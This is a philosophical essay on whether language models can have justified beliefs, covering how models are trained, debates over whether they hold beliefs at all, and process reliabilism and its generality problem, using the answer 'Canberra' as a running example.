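# Whether AI systems can have justified beliefs, and whether their training history matters

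## Warrant, justification and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on very large collections of text. Epistemology is the part of philosophy concerned with knowledge and with what makes a belief a good one to hold. If a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, the model may correctly answer "Canberra". A program that picked at random among Australia's eight state and territory capitals would also give that answer about one time in eight, but only by luck. Epistemologists can therefore ask what would make the language model's answer more than a lucky guess, and whether it matters how the model came to give it.

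### Knowledge, and what true belief leaves out

*Epistemic Justification*, an introductory textbook chapter by Long, defines believing something as thinking that it is true. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true because Canberra is the capital, whatever anyone thinks. Knowledge takes more than a belief that happens to be true. In *Warrant*, Plantinga describes a climber who has travelled two thousand miles to the mountains and is desperate to climb. The forecast is for high winds, rain, sleet and snow, but he is an incurable optimist and believes that tomorrow will be sunny. The forecast turns out to be wrong and his belief true, but he didn't know that it would be sunny.

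The climber lacks epistemic justification, which is a good standing for his belief with respect to truth. The word "epistemic" excludes any other merit a belief might have. His optimism may keep his spirits up, but that is no reason to think the sun will shine. A justified belief can still be false. In Long's example, someone has the visual experience of a tree and so believes that a tree is there. That person is ordinarily justified, although a realistic hallucination could produce the same experience. The truth or falsity of a model's answer therefore does not by itself show whether something went wrong in how the model produced it.

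The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) reports that by the 1960s epistemologists generally agreed that knowledge requires truth, belief and justification. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed with several cases that these three are not enough. In an older case of the same kind, which Plantinga takes from Bertrand Russell, someone glances at a stopped clock and believes that it is 3:43. The belief is correct, but only because the clock happened to stop exactly twenty-four hours earlier. Trusting a clock is reasonable enough, so the belief looks justified, even though it is true by accident. Most philosophers still regard justification as necessary for knowledge.

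### Two uses of the word "warrant"

Much of the literature on this subject speaks of "warrant" instead of justification, and it uses the word in two ways. For Plantinga, warrant is whatever must be added to true belief to make it knowledge. On that definition the person looking at the stopped clock cannot have enough warrant, since he does not know the time. Graham (2019), in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, draws the consequence bluntly: on Plantinga's use no true belief is warranted without being knowledge, and no false belief is warranted at all. (Plantinga allows warrant to come in degrees, so it is fairer to say that this holds of warrant in the degree that knowledge requires.)

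The weaker use of "warrant" comes from Tyler Burge, and Graham adopts it. Warrant in this sense contributes to knowledge without guaranteeing it, and a false belief can have it. Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, report that Burge takes warrant to consist in the normal exercise of a competence that is reliable in normal conditions. Burge calls a warrant a justification when a reason accessible to the believer contributes to it, as in deductive reasoning, and an entitlement when no such reason does, as when someone simply sees a red ball and believes that it is there. Most philosophers use "justification" more broadly, and Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, uses "warrant" and "justification" interchangeably for a property of beliefs that is a good route to truth and knowledge.

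From here on, "warrant" and "justification" are both used in this broad, weaker sense, to mean the standing a belief has when it is well formed with respect to truth. Plantinga's stronger sense is marked with his name. The weaker sense is more useful for machines because it leaves room to ask about false answers and does not require believers to be able to argue for their beliefs. Graham holds that young children have warranted beliefs without being able to give reasons for them. A language model, by contrast, will give reasons for "Canberra" on request, but it is unclear how much those reasons had to do with its answer. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a survey for engineers, warns that a readable explanation does not prove that an answer is correct.

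Philosophers also disagree about whether justification depends only on what is in the believer's mind. Internalists hold that it does, so two believers in the same mental state would be justified in believing the same things. Externalists hold that facts outside the mind also count, such as whether the belief was formed in a way that tends to produce true beliefs, so one of those two believers could be justified in a belief while the other was not.

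A model's training is over by the time it answers a question, so a strict internalist can count that training toward justification only through what it has left in the model's present state. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) upholds the internalist standard as the highest standard of knowledge, which shows that internalism is a live position in the debate about AI. Externalist accounts give the most weight to a system's history.

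### How a model comes to answer "Canberra"

A language model is a neural network, which is a long calculation containing a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. To write an answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. With suitable weights, "Canberra" gets a high probability after "The capital of Australia is", whereas with random weights the probabilities are arbitrary.

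Pre-training is the first and longest stage of the search for suitable weights. The training program takes a passage from the collection and compares the model's probabilities with the token that really does come next. It expresses the error as a single number, the loss. If p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, the usual loss L for that token is

L = −ln p.

Suppose that a passage reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", that "Canberra" is a single token, and that the model gave it a probability of 0.20. The loss is then about 1.61. Had the probability been 0.25, the loss would have been about 1.39, and at a probability of 1 it would have been zero. Calculus yields, for every weight w, the slope ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The program then changes each weight by a small amount in the opposite direction:

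new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. That is one step of gradient descent. In practice the program averages the loss over many passages before each step, so the change is a compromise between all of them. At no point does anyone enter a fact about Australia. The tendency to continue with "Canberra" builds up over a great many such steps, on text that mostly has the capital right and sometimes has it wrong.

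The scale of training is easiest to see when developers publish everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and release the data, the code and intermediate versions from every stage. An outsider could learn very little about this history from the finished weights alone. The larger of the two base models, with 32 billion weights, had an initial phase of pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter stages, one on selected material in mathematics, code and general knowledge and the other on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days, and the later training that turned the base model into one that reasons step by step took about nine more.

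A model fresh from pre-training continues text, so it may well follow a question about Australia with four more quiz questions. Developers therefore train it further, usually first on example answers for it to imitate and then by preference tuning. In the standard procedure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, people compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model's weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing the model too much. A newer method skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the target of both methods as the ranking of candidate behaviours, whereas the target in imitation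 is a single written answer.

This later training can take much less computation than pre-training. In Türkoğlu's account of InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, imitation and preference tuning together used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than two per cent of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3, the model on which InstructGPT was built.

Training on checkable rewards uses a program, rather than human preferences, to judge a model's answers. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero used fixed rules to reward correct final answers and the right format, without first training it to imitate example answers. Türkoğlu reports that its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check the result. A program can also check the name of a capital against a stored list, but a model's disposition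 to name Canberra as Australia's capital presumably comes mostly from pre-training.

After training, a model's weights usually stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that models deployed this way learn nothing from their conversations with users. Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, explains that a chatbot that recalls a user's details is consulting a separate database, much as it would consult an attached file. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that sells such a memory system, leave a model's weights alone and have it write short rules after each task, which it can look up later. Its success rate on simulated banking requests rises. There are experimental exceptions,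 such as a system that generates its own training data and updates its own weights, which MIT EECS describes in *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*.

If the Australian government had moved to Melbourne after training ended, the model would still output "Canberra", by the same calculation, because its weights are frozen. A system that searches documents before it answers can avoid this error, but only to the extent that its documents are current. In a small test Türkoğlu recounts, a system using a 2016 copy of Wikipedia correctly named 70% of that year's world leaders, but only 4% of the leaders in 2018. The Canberra example is simpler because the model uses only the question and its weights.

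The answer "Canberra" is thus the product of both the training, which changed the model's weights over weeks, and the calculation that runs from the question to the answer, which takes a moment and leaves the weights unchanged. A theory that judges a belief by the process that produced it has to specify whether that process is the training, the calculation or both.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

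One can ask whether the system's own belief that Canberra is the capital is justified. This question assumes that the system has beliefs, which many people deny.

A user who reads "Canberra" may be justified in believing it even if the model is not. *Are language models rational?* (2024) uses the example of dictionaries, from which people learn about the world, although it seems doubtful that a dictionary knows anything. Conversely, even if a model's belief were perfectly well formed, a user who trusted everything they read on a screen might still have a poor basis for accepting it.

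Some writers assess a model's answers regardless of what goes on inside it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) treats "The capital of France is Paris" as a claim that can be assessed this way, and contrasts it with a model saying that a package will arrive on Tuesday when it has no access to tracking data. This is a sensible way to criticise outputs, but it doesn't answer the question about belief. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) counts a model's true belief as knowledge if the model, or its inference, is partially interpretable. This seems to mix the question about outputs with the question about belief. Whether researchers can interpret an inference depends partly on their tools, and better tools would give them better grounds for trusting the model without making its belief any better formed.

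The philosophical accounts divide most sharply on whether a model's training history helps to make its beliefs justified or is only evidence that they are. A factory certificate is evidence that a thermometer is accurate, but a thermometer without one may be just as accurate. A banknote, however, is genuine partly because it came from the mint, and a perfect copy made elsewhere is a forgery. If justification is like accuracy, a developer's training records are only evidence that helps people decide whether to trust the answer "Canberra". If it is like being genuine, the training history is part of the justification itself, whether or not anyone looks it up.

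### Three families of account

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when the type of process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. On this view, whether the Canberra answer is justified depends on how often answers produced in that way are true.

Historical accounts hold that a belief's present justification depends partly on how the believer acquired it. On the opposing view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "current time-slice" approach, justification depends only on the believer's mental states at the moment in question. Goldman's reliabilism is a historical theory. He holds that a conclusion reached by good reasoning is justified only if the beliefs it started from were justified too. On a historical account, it matters where the model's disposition to answer "Canberra" came from, for example whether it came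 from atlases and encyclopaedias or from a file of invented quiz answers in which this one happened to be right.

Proper-function accounts hold that a warranted belief must come from faculties that are properly performing their function of producing true beliefs. For Plantinga, a design plan determines a faculty's function, and God or evolution may have supplied that plan. *Warrant, Functions, History* (Graham 2014) instead bases functions on past feedback that explains why a process persists, and counts trial-and-error learning as a source of such functions alongside natural selection. The question is then whether training has given any part of the model the function of producing truths, and whether that part was performing this function when the model answered "Canberra".

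## Whether an AI system has beliefs that could be justified

Process reliabilism, historical accounts and proper-function accounts all judge beliefs. If the system that outputs "Canberra" has no beliefs, these theories have nothing in it to judge, and its training history cannot matter to a justification it could never have. The objection runs:

1. Only beliefs can be epistemically justified.
2. AI systems have no beliefs.
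3. Therefore nothing in an AI system can be epistemically justified.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Most of the debate is about whether AI systems have beliefs, which depends largely on what a belief is.

### Representing the world

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that nearly every theory of belief appeals to some combination of dispositions to act and internal states that represent the world. They look for these representations in a model's activations, the temporary numbers the network calculates as it processes a text.

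Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists contained only codes such as F5 and D6, without the board or the rules, but the model learned to continue them with mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that receives only the model's activations, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe's error rate was 1.7%.

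This alone does not show that the model represents the board, because a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the position using rules learned during its own training. So the researchers edited the activations to encode a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit. The model was evidently using the information that the probe had found.

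The activations carry information about the board and affect the output, and some theories of representation require little more. Others also require something like ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein's example is a network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), which first memorised its examples and later switched to a general method that worked on new sums. Structural theories require internal states to be arranged in a way that mirrors the things they represent. GPT-3's handling of colour suggests such an arrangement. It had learned from text alone, but after seeing a few examples that paired numerical colour codes with shades of red, it could match codes with blues. On other theories, what a state represents depends on a history of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein think that training meets this condition too.

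Othello covers only a small part of the world, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that its rules work much like a grammar. They also report a result closer to the Canberra case: Gurnee and Tegmark could extract the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama-2, a family of models trained on text. When plotted, these locations look like a map of the world. Vafa and colleagues, however, found that models that do well on standard tests differ in how coherent their internal models are. The evidence for some representation is good, but a system can represent something without having beliefs. A thermometer has no beliefs, even though it has an internal state that tracks the temperature and drives its display.

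### Acting on a belief

Beliefs also guide action. Someone who believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry will take an umbrella. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have dispositions of this kind. They think this depends crucially on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

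A system that works through a long task with tools gives an observer more behaviour to explain than a chatbot does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, programs that use a language model to form plans and act on them, and concludes that a wide range of theories of belief entail that such systems can have beliefs. Psychofunctionalists may disagree. They hold that a belief is whatever state plays the role that scientific psychology discovers beliefs play in humans, and an artificial system's internal workings may be too unlike a human's to include such a state.

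### Answers that change with the wording

Stability matters because a belief is about a fact, whereas a prompt is a particular string of words. *Defining Knowledge* gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". One answer suggests that the model believes Berlin to be the capital, and the other is just as good evidence that it doesn't. The simplest description is that it has two habits of continuing text, each tied to its own string, and no view about Germany at all. Nobody can then ask whether its belief is well formed, because there is no saying which belief that would be. (The research cited for these inconsistencies dates from 2020 to 2022, and newer models may well do better on capitals.)

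Some variation in a system's answers doesn't count against its having beliefs. Systems usually pick tokens with a degree of randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Suppose that a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 however the user asks for Australia's capital. Random sampling will make it output something else about three times in a hundred, but "Canberra" is always its most probable answer. Variation does count against belief if the ranking of answers depends on the wording, as it would if "Canberra" got 0.97 on one wording and 0.30 on another, with "Sydney" ahead of it.

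It is less clear how strongly such failures count as evidence. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) urge caution about inferring from them that a model lacks a mental capacity, since a model can have a capacity without always showing it. Models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters, so the mistake is more a problem with their input than with their counting. Similarly, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it should have been Noah, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs about the Bible.

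These replies work well against an argument from one odd failure. They are weaker when a model's answer changes between plain paraphrases of the same question, because nothing obvious corresponds to the poor eyesight. It seems best to decide fact by fact whether a model has a belief. The same model could have a belief about Canberra, where its answers are consistent, and none about the capital of some obscure province.

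### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. They imagine Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees the flying animal, though everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. What Sita said seems false, even though her listeners could easily interpret it in a way that makes it true. Her intention must therefore help determine what "bat" means here.

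Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. A set of marks could belong to any number of possible languages, so a speaker has to select one set of conventions. The speaker need not do this consciously. It is enough that Sita's thought about the animal explains why she says "bat".

They give several reasons for denying even this much to a model. The system encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about caves or cricket. Training teaches the model only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens tend to occur together. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she consults her memories of the subway, but on their view a model has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult.

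The claim about "bat" holds only for the first step of the calculation. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer of the network updates the numbers for a word based on the surrounding text, so the later states for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. A model trained on tokens can also represent things other than tokens. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict the next code in a list, but it developed a representation of the board, presumably because that helped it to predict.

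Other philosophers deny that reference requires substantial intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Mandelkern and Linzen in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she is still talking about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. The words in a model's training text also have a history of meaningful use. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's history matters apart from any question of justification, because it connects the model's word "Canberra" to the city. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark.

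Even if a model's outputs are meaningless, it does not follow that the model has no beliefs. A person who speaks no French can have plenty of beliefs, but a French sentence she copied out would express none of them. The part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that counts against belief is their claim that models have no attitudes about anything except tokens, and evidence from inside networks puts that claim in doubt. They allow that people can acquire true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs, so their conclusion has little bearing on what users can learn from a model.

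### "It only predicts the next token"

A more familiar objection is that a model merely predicts the next token, so we need not credit it with beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues call such arguments etiological because they appeal to how the model or its output came about. The argument works only if the explanation from prediction competes with the explanation from belief and is the better of the two.

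Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that explaining a model's output as next-word prediction usually rules out a mental capacity or tells us much about the output. A neurological explanation of why someone reached for a glass doesn't show that the person wasn't thirsty. Similarly, predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, so a model trained on prediction could still learn to add. The prediction explanation is also uninformative because it fits any output. If we instead credit the model with a particular capacity, we can predict what else it should be able to do.

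The Canberra case supports them. Training on text that mostly names the capital correctly explains the model's answer, much as a school atlas might explain a child's. The atlas is no reason to deny that the child believes the answer. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that debunking sometimes succeeds. For example, a model trained on many human descriptions of experience could produce such descriptions without having any experiences, so its reports are poor evidence of consciousness.

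Answering objections does not establish that models have beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that people's readiness to credit chatbots with beliefs is some evidence that chatbots have them, though good reasons could overturn it. This evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, could also dupe people. Their lean notion of belief is more useful. An "F-belief", named after the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is an internal state that has a claim as its content and plays the causal role that everyday psychology gives to beliefs. They concede that human belief may involve more. But an F-belief is true or false and is produced by some process, so process reliabilism can assess it. Under a theory that requires believers to grasp their reasons, more would be needed.

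### What experts said in 2024, and Paul's alternative

*Defining Knowledge* turned five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. In its survey, 105 people rated how far they agreed with a plain-language version of each definition, not with the conditions for models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the respondents, 50.4% considered themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. In the table, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagree" a rating of 1 or 2.

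| Definition of knowledge | Condition for a model to know a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true; the model has high confidence in it and in everything that follows from it, and in nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, the model has high confidence in it, and the model or its inference is partially interpretable | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
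| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, the model believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive success | The model probably meets the true-belief condition for the claim and for relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

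The true-belief condition is far too strict as it stands, since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. In a small demonstration, Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed it by answering that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. Many people would give the same three answers, taking the last as a remark about mammals in general. The virtue definition, which had the broadest support, makes what a belief is based on part of the test. *Defining Knowledge* suggests checking this in a model by tracing the claim to training data and seeing whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable data.

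54% of the philosophers said that language models don't actually know anything, and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes. More people thought that models could know things in theory, including 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists. These percentages come from about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists. People who said no could have doubted that models have beliefs, that those beliefs are justified, or only that the models of the time knew anything.

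In *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), the philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which the models gain by using next-word generation as an instrument. They contrast it with people's "worldly knowledge", and ask how far a model's instrumental knowledge incorporates the kind of structured model of the world that cognitive scientists attribute to people. The answer can be a matter of degree. A network that produced "Canberra" only by matching strings would have little or no worldly knowledge of Australia, while one that also connected the name with a place on the map and a seat of government would have more. An answer by degrees fits the evidence from probes better than a yes or no does, though it doesn't settle how much of a world model a belief requires.

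### Assessing the output instead

Someone who thinks models have no beliefs can still hold that things other than beliefs, such as claims, can be justified. A published forecast, for example, can be well or badly supported whatever the forecaster privately thinks. *The Polite Liar*, which denies that models have beliefs, holds that a model's claims should be no more confident than the evidence available to it warrants. By this standard, a model that names a parcel's delivery day without access to tracking data makes an unwarranted claim, even if the parcel arrives that day.

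This approach can catch faults that a study of beliefs would miss. *The Polite Liar* imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right, so its confidence matches its accuracy exactly. But if it states every answer flatly, users who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time without warning.

But this approach relies on the idea of the evidence a system has, which is clear enough in the parcel case and much less clear in the "Canberra" case. A model answering from its weights isn't consulting an atlas, so whatever warrant it has must lie in the state that training left behind. Deciding when such a state supports a claim is very close to the original question about belief.

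An output is also too short-lived for some theories of justification. A reliabilist can still ask how often outputs produced in a certain way are true. But a historical account concerns a belief that someone acquires at one time and still holds later, perhaps after forgetting the source or meeting contrary evidence, and a system does not hold an output over time in this way. Many outputs are also not claims, such as a line of dialogue in a story the user requested.

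### What could be justified

Any justification could belong to several things. A single output is the easiest to inspect, but it may be correct by chance. A program that picks at random among eight capitals will sometimes output "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia.

Training stores longer-lasting information in the weights. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which is roughly knowledge that explains a pattern of performance, even if the knower can't state it. Researchers can also deliberately train false claims into the weights. Still, weights are not a list of sentences, and information that no question ever brings out is a poor candidate for a belief.

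An AI system has a stable disposition to answer "Canberra" if it gives that answer to differently worded questions about Australia's capital and relies on it in other tasks, such as planning a visit to the Australian parliament. The system's weights sustain this disposition, and its individual outputs display it. People's beliefs also persist when they aren't in use, since someone who is asleep still believes that Canberra is the capital.

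If a user asks a model to play a medieval astronomer, it may output that the Sun goes round the Earth, even if it would give the modern answer to a direct question. The belief that the Sun goes round the Earth then belongs to the simulated astronomer, if to anyone. The helpful assistant in an ordinary chatbot is a harder case, because it can also be seen as a character, one that later training has made the default. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) is part of a continuing debate about whether a mind, if there is one, would belong to the model or the persona.

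From here on, a model's "belief" means a stable disposition to answer a question in a certain way. The disposition must survive ordinary rewording, not depend on a role the user has assigned, and work through internal states that represent what the answer is about. If a model's answers change when the question is reworded in ordinary ways, it has no belief on the matter. Readers who think real belief requires more can treat the word as shorthand for this disposition. Training produces the disposition, it lasts as long as the weights stay frozen, and the answers it yields are true or false, so all three families of account can be applied to it.

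## Reliabilism: justification from how often a process yields truth

Process reliabilists judge a belief by how often the process that produced it yields truths. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) aimed to explain when beliefs are justified without using "justified" or related terms such as "has good grounds". He allowed only terms like "believes", "is true" and "causes". This restriction makes the theory easy to apply to a network, since anyone with an answer key can count the network's true answers without first deciding whether it has good grounds for them.

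Goldman begins with theories that ignore why a person holds a belief, and finds counterexamples to each. In one counterexample, Nelson believes a complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. His belief could not be false, but it isn't justified. Goldman concludes that the cause of a belief matters to whether it is justified. Bad causes, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, all often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Beliefs also seem to be more justified when the process that produces them is more reliable. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it was a goat than someone who glimpsed it far away.

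In its simplest form, the reliability R of a type of process T is a ratio:

R(T) = true beliefs that T produces ÷ all beliefs that T produces.

A belief is justified if R(T) reaches some threshold. Goldman leaves the threshold vague but puts it below 100%, so justified beliefs can be false. In a later version of the theory, which Alston discusses in *Goldman on Epistemic Justification*, Goldman seems to want a single minimum above 50% for every process. Alston thinks this is a mistake, because people are much worse at working out each other's motives than at seeing what is in front of them, yet a careful judgement about a colleague's ambitions can still be justified. He would set the standard for each kind of process by what one can realistically expect of it, perhaps with an absolute minimum for all.

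### Goldman's clauses

The theory's base clause covers processes that take no beliefs as input, such as seeing. If such a process is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified.

Reasoning and memory do take beliefs as input, and even excellent reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore asks only that such processes be conditionally reliable, which means that a sufficient proportion of their outputs are true when their inputs are true. His recursive clause makes the resulting belief justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from were themselves justified. (That last requirement is what makes his theory a historical one.)

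The base clause seems to apply to what a model learns from its pre-training text, because that text is not one of the model's beliefs. The recursive clause applies when a model works something out. Suppose a user asks whether Australia or New Zealand has the capital farther south, and the model reasons from the positions of Canberra and Wellington. Its conclusion is justified only if its beliefs about the two cities were justified.

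Conditional reliability can vary a good deal with the kind of input. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models were confident and accurate when given true evidence relevant to the question. Irrelevant evidence lowered their confidence and accuracy, and they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence can also be true, so a model may reason well from one kind of true input and badly from another.

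Goldman admits in a note that the two clauses have an awkward consequence for long chains of reasoning. Suppose each step is right 95% of the time when the previous steps were right, and nothing later corrects a mistake. The probability that every step is right is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for a ten-step argument, and about 36% for a twenty-step one. But each step is conditionally reliable, so the conclusion is still justified under the two clauses. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without noticing this problem, and that one could strengthen the clauses. For models that write out hundreds of steps before answering, it seems better to measure the reliability of the whole chain.

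Goldman adds a further condition to handle an example in which Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, and they tell him that he had amnesia at seven and later developed false memories of that time. They made the story up, but Jones ignores it and keeps believing his memories, which are genuine. His memory is reliable, yet his beliefs don't seem justified, because he has disregarded his parents' testimony, which epistemologists call a defeater. Goldman's revised clause therefore requires that the believer had no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. He means processes such as recalling and weighing evidence one already has, and he admits that "available" is vague.

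The idea of an available process is especially vague for a network. Suppose that a model's instructions, which are normally accurate, say falsely that an error corrupted the geography in its training text. If the model can weigh such warnings but still answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, its belief loses its justification. A cruder model that cannot use warnings has no such process available, so its belief stays justified. It is odd that a model should do better by being less capable. Goldman says that the neglected process must be one that the believer could and should have used, but how often a process yields true beliefs does not settle what a network should be able to do.

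### Which process is it?

Reliability is a property of types of process. A single run of a network yields one answer, true or false, so we can calculate a meaningful ratio of true answers only if we group that run with others. The generality problem is that runs can be grouped in many ways. Goldman noticed it in 1979, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it is perhaps the most widely discussed problem for his theory.

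In a hypothetical example, a model correctly answers 960 of 1,000 geography questions and 60 of 200 questions about the birth dates of obscure people.

| Description of the process | Correct answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering geography questions | 960 of 1,000 | 96% |
| Answering questions about obscure birth dates | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Answering factual questions | 1,020 of 1,200 | 85% |

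Suppose the threshold for justification is 80%. A correct birth date is then unjustified if the process is answering birth-date questions, but justified if the process is answering factual questions. "Canberra" is justified under both descriptions, but under the broad one only because the invented test contains so much geography. If the test had contained 1,000 questions of each kind and the model's accuracy on each kind had stayed the same, its overall reliability would have been 63%, and "Canberra" would have been unjustified under the broad description, even with no change to the network.

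The same problem arises for people. In the encyclopedia's example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree near his house. He is using perception, vision, and the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and each may have a different reliability. Nobody can open up Smith to see which process he used. Researchers can inspect every number in a network, but that may not settle which process's reliability counts.

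Sorting by topic is the easiest method, and it gives sensible results in the table. Its weakness is that topics contain smaller topics. Geography includes capitals, which include the capital of Australia, and a model that always gets that one question right has a perfect record on it. Goldman also proposes that the relevant processes be content-neutral, so that they can operate on inputs about anything, which would exclude sorting by topic. He gives the example of believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, this process would never lead to error, but Goldman doesn't think that this would make the resulting beliefs justified.

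Sorting processes by internal mechanism is better supported. Several philosophers hold that the relevant type is the information-processing procedure that the believer's mind carries out. Jack Lyons also includes in the type the values of any variables that affect the procedure in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision. Sorting by mechanism works well for the small network trained on clock arithmetic, since its early memorising and its later general method are different procedures.

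A large language model's processing is harder to divide into types. In one sense the model follows the same procedure for every question, since it uses the same weights in the same order. That procedure is the broad type, which is 85% reliable. But the activations differ from one question to the next, so a type defined by the exact activations covers only one question and is either 100% or 0% reliable. The useful types lie in between. Researchers may find that one set of internal states handles places and another handles dates, but they may also find subdivisions of each. According to the encyclopedia, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this worry about humans, doubting that psychology would always single out one type. James Beebe's rule, which divides types wherever the division makes a statistical difference, won't help much either. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that it either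 fails to pick out one type or ends up separating true beliefs from false ones.

A third way to sort the model's answers is by its confidence. Suppose the model gave a high probability to 50 of its 200 birth dates, and 45 of those were right, while only 15 of the other 150 were. Its confident answers about birth dates are then 90% reliable and its unconfident ones 10%. Confidence applies to any subject, so it meets Goldman's restriction. It also influences which answer the system gives, so it is a good candidate for one of Lyons's variables. People have feelings of confidence too, but nobody can read them off as numbers.

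Someone still has to choose the confidence cut-off, and a stricter one will usually leave fewer answers with a better record. The topic also matters, because if equally confident answers are right 99% of the time about capitals and 70% about birth dates, it would be strange to ignore the difference. A network gives reliabilists better evidence than a human mind does, because they can test any proposed type of process on thousands of cases, but they still have to choose the type.

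Goldman has more recently argued that nobody needs a unique type. In his example, which the encyclopedia recounts, Geraldine sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, and her friend Henry can see that she has a reliable way of shooting even if he can't describe it in detail. This is persuasive for a steady performer like Geraldine, but less helpful when the record is as uneven as the one in the table, where passing or failing depends on the description.

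A reliabilist also has to decide what counts as part of the process. Goldman, with some hesitation, counts only events inside the believer's nervous system, because he thinks justification depends on how well a believer handles the input that reaches him. For a model answering from its weights, the obvious equivalent of the nervous system is the network. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) compares a clinician who consults a language model alone with one who uses the same model as part of a larger system. That system retrieves passages from accredited guidelines, displays conflicts between sources and requires the clinician to verify each assertion before it enters the medical record. The network is the same in both cases, but the two arrangements may differ greatly in reliability.

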